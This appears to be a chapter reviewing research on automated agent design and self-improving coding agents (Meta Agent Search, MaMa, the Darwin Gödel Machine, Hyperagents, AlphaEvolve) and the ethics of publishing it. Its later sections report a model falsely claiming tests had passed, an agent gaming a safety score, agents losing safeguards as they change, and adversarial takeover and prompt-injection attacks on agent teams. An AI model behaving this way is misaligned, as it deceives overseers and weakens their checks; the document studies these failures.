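In neural architecture search, random sampling from a good search space often did as well as a clever algorithm. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran a similar comparison for agents. They used the same kinds of question, GPT-4o as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 inside the agents, ran 30 rounds, and did everything three times. They varied only what the meta agent could read:

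- Everything so far, as in Meta Agent Search.
- Only the seven hand-made agents. The meta agent never learns what it has already tried, so each round is a fresh attempt from the same starting point.
- The seven best agents found so far.

| Score on new questions | Best hand-made agent | Reading everything | Reading only the hand-made agents | Reading the seven best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
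| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The full archive did worse than no archive of discoveries. El and colleagues conclude that selecting the best ancestors is better still. On the questions used in the search, it was ahead by 0.3 points for the best agent and 1.9 for the average of the top 15, but that advantage disappeared on new questions. The exact order is unreliable, since there were three runs with standard deviations of up to 8 points. Still, a method whose central idea is to build on earlier discoveries should beat one that ignores them, and in these runs it didn't.

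Clune's argument about AGI depends on an open-ended search that builds on its own discoveries. Such a search could in principle keep improving, because each success gives later attempts a better starting point. If each design is instead a fresh attempt, extra rounds bring less and less. With scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. The ARC story seemed to be an example of a search building on its discoveries, but El and colleagues found little sign that Meta Agent Search did this, at least over 30 rounds.

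El and colleagues also measured how much the designs differed in behaviour, using cosine similarity to compare which questions each agent got right. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the number of questions both agents solved, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each solved. Two agents that each solve 60 questions, 50 of them the same, have a similarity of 50/60, or 0.83. By this measure most designs resembled one another, and choosing the seven best as parents made the designs more alike. Agents with high scores necessarily share many right answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a measure that also counts shared mistakes, and saw similar trends.

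El and colleagues report a result that could suggest the designs complement each other, but they did not compare it with running a single agent 90 times. In mathematics, three runs given only the hand-made agents to read produced 90 agents. At least one of the 90 solved each of 95.3% of the questions used in the search, while the best single agent averaged 56.2%. Someone who always knew which agent to trust could therefore get far more questions right. But a model's answers vary from one call to the next, so a single agent run 90 times would also solve many questions at least once.

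### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money before anyone uses the agent, and its designs usually make more model calls than simple ones. El and colleagues therefore compared the cost of a correct answer. Let C be the cost of the search, c<sub>d</sub> and a<sub>d</sub> the cost per question and the accuracy of the designed agent, and c<sub>h</sub> and a<sub>h</sub> the same for the best hand-made agent. The costs per correct answer are equal after

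$$n=\frac{C}{c_h\,\dfrac{a_d}{a_h}-c_d}$$

questions. If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself.

In a hypothetical example, a $300 search raises accuracy from 65% to 73%, and the hand-made agent costs 4 cents a question. If the new agent costs 4.2 cents a question, it breaks even on cost per correct answer after about 103,000 questions. If it costs 5 cents, it never breaks even.

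When the meta agent read only the hand-made designs, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions each for reading comprehension and general knowledge, but mathematics and science never reached one. When it read the full archive, none of the four tests reached a break-even point.

That is bad news for a company that wants cheap answers to easy questions. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because someone who wants a system to do what no system has done before will gladly pay ten times as much per answer, and the formula doesn't count the benefit of solving a problem that the hand-made agent can't solve at any price.

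### Stronger models

GPT-3.5 made so many mistakes that almost any checking helped. Stronger models make fewer, so a design found for a weak model might help them little. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a search that helped GPT-5.4 on long computer tasks, but the broader comparisons since 2025 have produced conflicting results.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared Meta Agent Search and five other automatic methods with a vote among five drafts, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model from OpenAI. On most tests, which included science questions, software repair and research in a large collection of documents, voting was at least as accurate and often cost less than a tenth as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the automatic designs significantly improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini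 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that a complicated design helps only when the model is good enough to use it.

Hu and colleagues put voting in the archive at the start, so a search that could also return one of its starting agents should do no worse than voting, except through bad luck in the scoring. When Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the automatic designs closely, they found agents with different titles doing the same job, and elaborate systems that in practice amounted to a vote.

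They then built a task to suit a team of agents. Given a month of share prices for several companies, the system must work out which investor could first have reached a certain profit. Each investor can be analysed separately, and most of the price table is irrelevant to any one of them. The automatic designs still lost to voting. The researchers also designed a system by hand, in which one agent extracted prices, another did the calculations, and ordinary code compared the results. It did better than both the automatic designs and voting, except with GPT-4o, which was too weak at the reasoning. The searches had missed good designs that people were able to find, which casts doubt on the claim that search will find better designs than people do.

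Two other results favour search. *AgentSwift* (2025) reports that agents found with the small model GPT-4o mini worked well on other models. *ADIAS*, from August 2026, tested searches on this year's models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Alongside the archive, its method keeps a list of recurring failures, with the evidence for each, the attempted repairs and their results, and whether the failure has come back. The search marks a failure as fixed only after two rounds in a row without it. Each revision changes at most three parts of the agent, which makes it easier to tell which change helped.

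After ten rounds, its agents beat the strongest competitor by an average of 25.2% across five interactive tests, such as customer service, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The competitors were four other automatic methods and one hand-made agent. Removing the list, or the planning based on it, lowered performance by up to 40.7%. This fits what El and colleagues found. A collection of old designs is of little use to a meta agent, but a record of what has been tried and what went wrong may help it a great deal.

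The two 2026 studies differ mainly in their tasks and in what they compare the searched designs against. An agent serving a customer can't issue several different refunds and then vote on the best one, so the cheap voting method that did well against the other searches is hard to apply. However, *ADIAS* used small subsets of older tests, and the only hand-designed agent in its comparison was fairly basic. Its method also begins by looking up public information about the task, which may explain some of its lead. Searched designs can still help recent models in long tasks with many steps. No study here shows a search that speeds up as it goes along.

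### The reasons for publishing

Hu and colleagues write that their new field "could potentially contribute to an even faster way to create" AGI than manual design. They say that whether people should pursue AGI at all is beyond the paper's scope and refer readers to earlier discussions, including Clune's essay, but they believe publishing this work is "net beneficial".

They give two reasons for publishing. The first is that anyone with paid access to a good model can easily program a powerful search without expensive hardware, and the community should know this so that it can take it into account. The second is that openness may encourage work on safe versions, meaning searches that neither run harmful code while looking for designs nor create dishonest or harmful agents. One idea they find promising is simply to ask the meta agent to be safe and to create only helpful, harmless and honest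 agents.

They also warn other researchers about running code written by a model, and recommend doing so in a sealed environment. They thought it highly unlikely that the models of 2024 would do anything overtly malicious, but such code can still do damage by mistake.

Hu and colleagues' conclusion about the net effect is weak because it sets aside the effect of an earlier AGI. If a method may hasten AGI, that effect is probably the largest item in the calculation, whether good or bad. In 2019 Clune at least gave a reason to think the balance was positive, which was that technology has mostly done more good than harm.

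The researchers could have offered a better defence, that their experiment was too small to affect when AGI arrives. It only tested simple programs built around an old model on school mathematics questions. But this defence would have fit poorly with their claim, a few pages earlier, that automated design may be the fastest path to powerful agents. Researchers who make a large claim about a method to interest their colleagues should also apply that claim when they assess the method's risks.

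One clear benefit of openness was that El and colleagues could copy the setup closely, down to the models and starting agents, and discover that the archive wasn't helping. If Hu and colleagues had kept the method private, outsiders might have heard only that an AI had learned to invent better AI agents, and worried more than the evidence justified. Openness also let others improve the method. Meta Agent Search is one of the approaches that *ADIAS* aimed to surpass.

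### What ease of use implies

The argument from ease conflates how easy a method is to use once explained with how easy it is to think of, and these have opposite implications for publication.

If a method is easy to use, that is a reason for caution about publishing it. Thousands of people could use instructions for a $300 experiment, but very few could use instructions for a machine that costs a billion dollars. There is more reason to publish if the method is also easy to invent, because withholding it does little good when other people are about to have the same idea.

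By 2024, other researchers were close to publishing a similar search. Hu and colleagues themselves describe a system, published that June, that learned an agent's prompts, tools and workflow together. STOP, a program that improves its own code, had appeared in 2023. If Hu and colleagues had not published, it seems reasonable to guess that someone else would have done so about half a year later. In the simple model used earlier for Clune's essay, publishing half a year sooner brings AGI forward by about nine days if search has a 5% chance of being the first route to AGI, and by about two months if the chance is one in three. The case for publishing was therefore stronger in 2024 than in 2019, when hardly anyone was working on the idea.

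It's harder to say what the community was supposed to do with the warning. Because the method depends on paid access to models, one possible answer is that the companies selling access could check requests for customers who are searching for harmful agents and cut them off. That works only while the best models for the purpose stay on company computers, since anyone who downloads a model can run the same search in private.

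Hu and colleagues also mention readable code as a safeguard, though they present it as an advantage of searching in code rather than as a reason for publishing. A person can read the code to follow what each agent does, which is how anyone can notice the jumbled feedback in the ARC winner. But the comment beside the relevant line mentions only avoiding redundancy, so someone who trusted it would have missed the problem. Reading every design carefully is feasible for 30 short functions, but it would be a great deal of work for a search that produced thousands of long ones. Even then, the reader would see only the instructions to the model, not how the model will respond to them.

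Hu and colleagues also propose using the search to improve the meta agent itself. They didn't try it, but Clune's group later built agents that rewrite their own code.

### MaMa, a search that scores safety

Meta Agent Search rewarded performance but not safety. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) introduces a search that rewards both. It examines what happens in a team of agents with access to tools such as email or a bank account if an attack or a malfunction causes one agent to act against its owner's interests.

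They treat design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower answers with the best reply. The leader is a meta agent that proposes a team, specifying the agents, their tools and who may talk to whom. The follower is a meta-adversary that may take over one agent and tries to make the team do as much harm as possible. The meta agent looks for the design a that maximises

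$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,q(\tau)+\eta\,s(\tau')\,\right],$$

where τ is a record of the team at work in normal conditions and q rates its quality. The other record, τ′, comes from the same team under the most harmful attack, and s rates its safety. The number η sets how much safety counts, and the researchers gave it the same weight as quality.

The adversary tries 25 attacks on each design and reports the five that did the most harm. The meta agent reads about them, revises an earlier design and submits the result for another round. Language models rate quality and safety from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 50 cases. The search ran in six simulated environments. The average safety ratings in four of them were:

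| Environment | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, under attack | MaMa's design, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The starting designs already had common protections, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. MaMa mostly added agents that review or supervise the others and often required three agents to take part before the team could act. Quality stayed about the same or rose. When Nöther and colleagues turned off the adversary and searched for quality alone, the results were barely better and sometimes worse.

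A search can learn to produce designs that merely score well with the model rating them, so a separate test with fixed rules is more convincing. In that test, the attacker tried to cause one particular harmful action. It succeeded 17% of the time against MaMa's travel planner, compared with 56% against a design with the common protections, and its success rate was also lower in the other three environments. Against malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools, MaMa's designs were the best or equal best in three environments, but in the code-writing environment they did slightly worse than a simpler defence.

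Letting the adversary take over three agents during the search, which was meant to give stronger protection, lowered the quality of the personal assistant from 3.4 to 1.5. It did not reliably improve safety either, since the code-writing team's safety rating fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

MaMa is good evidence that a search will produce safer designs if safety is part of the score. But it fulfills only some of the hopes of 2024. Its designs resist a malicious agent within the team, but the method doesn't stop a user from searching for harmful agents, and it has no bearing on how soon AGI arrives. It also required the researchers to build an automatic attacker. They used GPT-5.1 as the meta agent, but chose Qwen3 for the adversary because other models had built-in refusals. Anyone can download Qwen3, so a company's safeguards are a limited barrier to this kind of work.

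Nöther and colleagues also published their code. They argue that their attacker poses little risk because it relies on being able to rewrite an agent's instructions, which few real attackers can do, and that the benefit of safer designs outweighs that risk. Their argument is more complete than the one in the 2024 paper because they identify the dangerous component and explain what limits it. But that limit comes from the access the researchers chose to give the attacker, and someone who copied the loop could give it more realistic access.

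## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent wrote new agents but never changed itself. If a meta agent could also improve itself, each improvement might make the next one easier to find, and progress might speed up. In 2025 Clune's group tested this with coding agents that edit their own code, starting from an idea more than twenty years old.

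### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist now at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware and software, whatever is known about its surroundings, and a quantity to maximise as its goal. A proof searcher works through pairs of candidate proofs and programs until it finds a proof that switching to the new program will increase that quantity, and the machine then switches. It can even delete the proof searcher if it has proved that it will do better without one.

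According to *Goedel Machines*, each such rewrite is the best possible one overall, within the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove. The machine can't make a useful change unless it can prove the benefit, which rules out nearly every change to a modern AI agent. For example, a tool that runs software tests may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

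Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system, the DGM, makes a change, measures the result on programming tasks and saves the new version, roughly as evolution tries out mutations. Testing makes self-modification practical, but it covers only what the tasks measure, so it can't guarantee, as a proof would, that a change serves the machine's whole goal.

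### One round of the search

The archive began with a single agent, which the researchers deliberately kept crude. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

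where α is its score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents that the search has not used much. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to become parents. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.

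A model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, and that copy becomes the child. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, OpenAI's o1, for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the alternatives. The agent therefore rewrote its own code, but it followed instructions from a stronger model that it couldn't change.

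The child first attempts ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. The search keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later descendant may turn its odd feature into something useful. About half of the children could still edit code.

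### What eighty rounds achieved

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark scores are a fairer measure, because an agent chosen for its score on 50 tasks was probably a little lucky on them.

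The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage. If an attempt changed nothing, or changed only test files, it tried again. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. People who build coding agents had thought of similar features, and OpenHands, a hand-made agent that used the same model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. So the search turned a crude design into a competent one without human help, but it didn't surpass what people had already built. It did better on Polyglot, where its agent clearly beat Aider, a popular agent that people had developed against that benchmark for more than a year.

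OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These flaws weaken comparisons between models more than they weaken the DGM result, because the first and last DGM agents used the same model on the same tasks. Still, better tools may have given the model more chances to reproduce a memorized solution. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have been trained on it.

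A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for Meta Agent Search. Most of that cost came from using a demanding benchmark. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench but $5 on Polyglot, so a person with a modest budget could run a version of the search with a cheaper benchmark.

### Whether self-modification and the archive mattered

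To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the second row, new agents are created but never become editors themselves, much as in Meta Agent Search. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Self-modification would account for the other 11, which is a real contribution if the result holds up, but smaller than the headline gain of 30.

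This result may not hold up in full. Ten points on Polyglot are five tasks out of 50, and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full method, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3. Each version also had the same number of rounds but not the same budget. On SWE-bench, the full method cost about $22,000, and the versions in the second and third rows about $10,000 each. The cheaper versions might have improved further with another $12,000, although their progress had slowed by the end.

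The archive seems to have mattered more here than in the experiments of El and colleagues, who found that reading old designs didn't help a meta agent. But the two comparisons test different things. The DGM's archive lets the search return to earlier agents, and much of its benefit may come from this chance to recover from mistakes. Without the archive, one bad edit damages the only surviving agent, which then has to make the next edit. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that always discarded the worse version would have missed that agent.

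### Other models

The researchers put other models into the first and last agents without running the search again.

| Search ran on | Model inside the agent | First agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
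| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench the improvements carried over well, and they raised the score even more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the original model. On Polyglot they raised it by about one point. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but the Polyglot gain is too small to support that.

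On Polyglot, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the crude first agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above what o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of self-improvement. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the newer Claude did no better than the older one in the crude agent, but its score rose by 40 points when the researchers moved it to the evolved agent. How much a search can add therefore depends on whether the existing design limits the model, and it often doesn't when a strong model is working on short exercises.

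The designs also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The latter gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

### What stayed fixed

DGM agents could not change the weights of the model they ran on. They also had no control over how the search chose parents, kept its archive, tested children or asked for a diagnosis. The researchers imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce better models, but left that for later because of its cost.

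Because the model's weights are fixed, the search can only approach the best performance that some design could get from that model. Growth towards this ceiling can look like compounding at first, since early improvements help with later ones, but then it slows. A rising curve over 80 rounds is therefore consistent with both sustained compounding and growth towards a ceiling. Distinguishing between them requires measuring whether later agents are better at improving agents, and whether that advantage keeps growing.

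The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that programs better should also be better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a programming job. Two later projects tested parts of this assumption.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), from Schmidhuber's group at KAUST, found only weak support for the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The measures that the DGM and the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) used to choose parents had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually did. In SICA, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the best agent so far makes the next changes.

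Their own method scores an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole clade, the biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose that every agent takes ten tests. Agent A passes five and its two children pass two and three, while agent B passes four and its two children pass six and eight. A's clade has passed 10 of 30 tests, or 33%, and B's has passed 18, or 60%. The DGM's score term would favour A, but the new method would usually build on B. It chooses partly at random, so that an agent with few results still gets a chance. The clade's pass rate correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

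The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also stop testing a new agent that keeps failing, because it runs one test at a time and can return to an older agent whenever that looks more promising. The DGM runs a whole batch of tests on each new agent, even if the agent fails the first nine.

It reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% and 53.3% for the two earlier systems, and used less than half the computing time. The percentages would fit a set of 60 tasks, so its lead over the better of the two would be only two tasks, and the reduction in computing time is the more interesting result. Wang and colleagues also switched an agent that had evolved with GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, and found that it matched the best officially checked hand-made agents on a related benchmark.

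They prove that a system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could do everything a Gödel machine would do. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that only the final agent's score counts. Their system only estimates these values, so the theorem gives a reason to measure clades but guarantees little about the results.

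The agents could still edit only their own code, and The Decoder notes that the language model did not change. The KAUST researchers had improved the search procedure themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another branch of this work, in which agents change themselves during a task. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, builds itself new tools while fixing software.

### Hyperagents: whether the gains accumulate

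In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents control over more of the process. Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the DGM, did this project at Meta, with Clune again a co-author. The DGM's instructions for diagnosis suit only programming. In the paper's example, an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the meta agent that makes the changes in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite all of it, including itself.

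This made no difference in programming. Scores on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as before. The researchers then tried two other jobs: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times. The table gives median scores on new tasks. The maximum score for paper review is 1.

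| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every version except the one that people had adapted by hand. This is better evidence for self-modification than the single runs of 2025, but the zero scores make it look somewhat stronger than it is. The first agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the early progress was learning the format.

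Some of the agents' changes to their own code altered how they improved themselves. Hyperagents wrote programs to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that generation 55 had judged papers too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. *ADIAS* got good results by giving its search a list of past failures, and the hyperagents came up with something similar on their own.

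The most direct test of whether an agent had become better at improving agents used a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on the other two jobs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader. The median score of the best graders was 0.630, while the original meta agent got 0.0 in the same number of rounds. When the researchers transferred only the evolved meta agent, without the evolved task agent, the score was 0.620. The skill therefore carried over to the new job, though part of it may have been checking the answer format first.

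The researchers did not see improvements compound. In another test, they let both kinds of hyperagent keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, and the head start from earlier experience nearly disappeared. Hyperagents with that experience reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Improvement generally levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause, and the frozen model is an equally plausible one. They write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

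Two smaller results are consistent with this. The search raised the accuracy of a good hand-made grader from 56.1% to 60.1%, a far smaller gain than when it started from a grader that didn't work at all. When the agents were allowed to rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they reinvented textbook methods and did somewhat better than random choice but no better than the rule people had written, and neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

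The DGM and its successors show that agents can improve their own design and, to a degree, their skill at improving designs, but with a fixed model these gains have so far levelled off. Someone who expects rapid growth can fairly reply that all these experiments left out the most important step, training better models. Agents that could also do that could improve further. The DGM and its successors provide no evidence that agents can, though laboratories have their own measurements of automated AI research.

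### Precautions, release and the reasons given

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sealed environment with strict time limits, allowed changes only to the agent's own code, and monitored the scores and edits. Because the archive records every change, a person can trace any feature back to the agent that introduced it. The researchers found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. They warned, however, that in a more powerful version, a change that raises the score might open a security hole, small departures from what people want might grow over the generations, and the code might become too complicated for anyone to follow.

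The Darwin Gödel Machine researchers released their code and promised to release the full logs. The code has the sealed environment switched on by default and leaves out components that give an agent unusual access to a computer. In their ethics statement, the researchers say that the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits they name are better methods for controlled self-improvement that people can audit, and a demonstration of practical safeguards. The risk they consider is that someone might use a strong coding agent to write harmful programs.

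That comparison doesn't count an earlier AGI as a risk. In the paper's abstract, the researchers present it more as a benefit, writing that automation, if done safely, would speed up AI development and let people enjoy the results much sooner. Elsewhere they say there are good arguments for both tremendous good and tremendous harm. They are confident that their own work "was never unsafe" but accept that scaled-up versions could be. That is a convincing defence of running the experiment but a weaker one of publishing it, because other people will build the scaled-up versions and can turn off protections that are on by default.

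The better argument for release is again that withholding the work would have achieved little. Another group had posted SICA, which also edits its own code, a month before. A successor from KAUST followed within half a year, and more have appeared since, including *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Release also let outsiders check the claims, as it did with Meta Agent Search. The published costs, ablations and transfer scores show that the gains are smaller than the abstract suggests, and the KAUST group could compare its method directly with the DGM.

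For *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues took similar precautions, cut the agents off from the general internet, and published their code and experiment logs. They kept the outer search procedure fixed in the main experiments, partly for safety, but named loosening it as a promising next step. They also warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can check them, and that today's safeguards may stop being workable. They don't say at what point they would stop publishing.

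### Self-improvement aimed at safety

The researchers argue in their 2025 paper that the same loop could make agents safer if safety were part of the score, and they tried this on a small scale. In very long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had run none. The researchers scored agents out of 2 on avoiding such false reports. One agent reached 1.67 with better methods for detecting and removing them. Another got a perfect score by gaming the measure instead of solving the problem.

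As with *MaMa*, researchers have to check by other means that a higher safety score is real. Zhang and colleagues suggest a protection that self-improving agents in particular would need, a part of the system that the agent cannot edit and that can halt the rest. This part would also limit self-modification, so anyone who wants agents to rewrite everything has a reason to leave it out.

### Whether agents lose safety as they change

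An agent could also become less safe without any pressure to do so, because the score doesn't reward staying safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found this to be widespread in agents that learn from their own experience, even those built on leading models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents followed their safety training less closely as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools.

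A model can therefore pass every safety test before release and still end up in an agent that behaves worse. Frozen weights limit how capable a DGM agent can become, but they don't guarantee that it will behave well. Hyperagents are more exposed to this risk than the DGM because they developed persistent memory for themselves and relied on it.

The risk grows with each change. Suppose, for illustration, that each accepted edit has a 1% chance of weakening some safeguard without any test detecting it. The chance that at least one edit has done so is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%, after 20 edits and 63% after 100. Keeping only the agents with high scores would not correct this, and would make it worse if the safeguard lowered the agent's score.

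Zhang and colleagues watched for harmful behaviour during programming tasks, but they report no test of whether the last agent refused dangerous requests as reliably as the first. Outsiders could run such a test cheaply by giving the same harmful requests to each agent along one line of descent and checking whether refusals become rarer. They would not need to repeat the $22,000 search, because the code and the record of changes are public.

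## AlphaEvolve: results published, code withheld

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs for a given task, such as distributing work among computers, rather than for better agents. It uses the same kind of loop as Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). The DGM left the model it ran on unchanged, but Google has used one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries to slightly speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits.

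### How the loop works

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a first program that places the circles, which can be a poor one, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which for this problem must check that no circles overlap or extend outside the square and then add up the radii.

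*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the programs it has tested in a database with their scores. In each round, the system takes one program to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Ordinary code applies the edits, runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

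The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. To save computing time, a user can run easy tests on new programs first, then run the tests that need more computing only on the promising ones. The database keeps several separate populations of programs and preserves different kinds of good program, so the search is less likely to settle on one idea too early.

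AlphaEvolve raised the best known total on the circle problem from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dates from 1969.

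AlphaEvolve benefited from reading its own earlier discoveries, whereas El and colleagues had found that a search for agent designs did not. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same initial program each time, the results, averaged over three runs, were clearly worse on both problems they tried. The difference may be due to the scoring. A sum of radii is exact, but an agent's score on a small set of questions is partly luck, so a search over agents often builds on designs that scored well only by chance. AlphaEvolve also tests thousands of programs, while El and colleagues ran only 30 rounds.

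### Why it needs a score that a computer can work out

Nobody could read and judge thousands of programs, so an evaluation function scores them. The function also makes the models' mistakes harmless, because bad ideas get low scores. The user must be able to write such a function, or AlphaEvolve can't select among the programs. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement AlphaEvolve's main limitation and give the natural sciences as an example, since computers can simulate or automate only some experiments. AlphaEvolve can use a model to rate qualities such as simplicity, but its developers hadn't optimised it to depend on such ratings.

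Even where a score is possible, finding the right one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it toward valid solutions. In Clune's terms, people were still designing the learning environment, which he considered the hardest part to automate.

This loop suits some tasks in AI development, such as speeding up code, which a computer can time in seconds. Many other tasks are unsuitable because their results are too slow to test or can't be scored by a function. Testing whether a new training method improves the largest models may require training a large model, which takes far more computing than the roughly 100 compute-hours per program that Novikov and colleagues describe. Whether a line of research is worth starting can't be scored by any function.

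### What Google saved

The first saving came from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that wastes less, using a simulator fed with records of past workloads. Let x be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would use, and y the share of its free memory. The rule it found gives each machine the score

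$$-\left(x+y+\frac{y}{x}+\frac{x}{y}\right),$$

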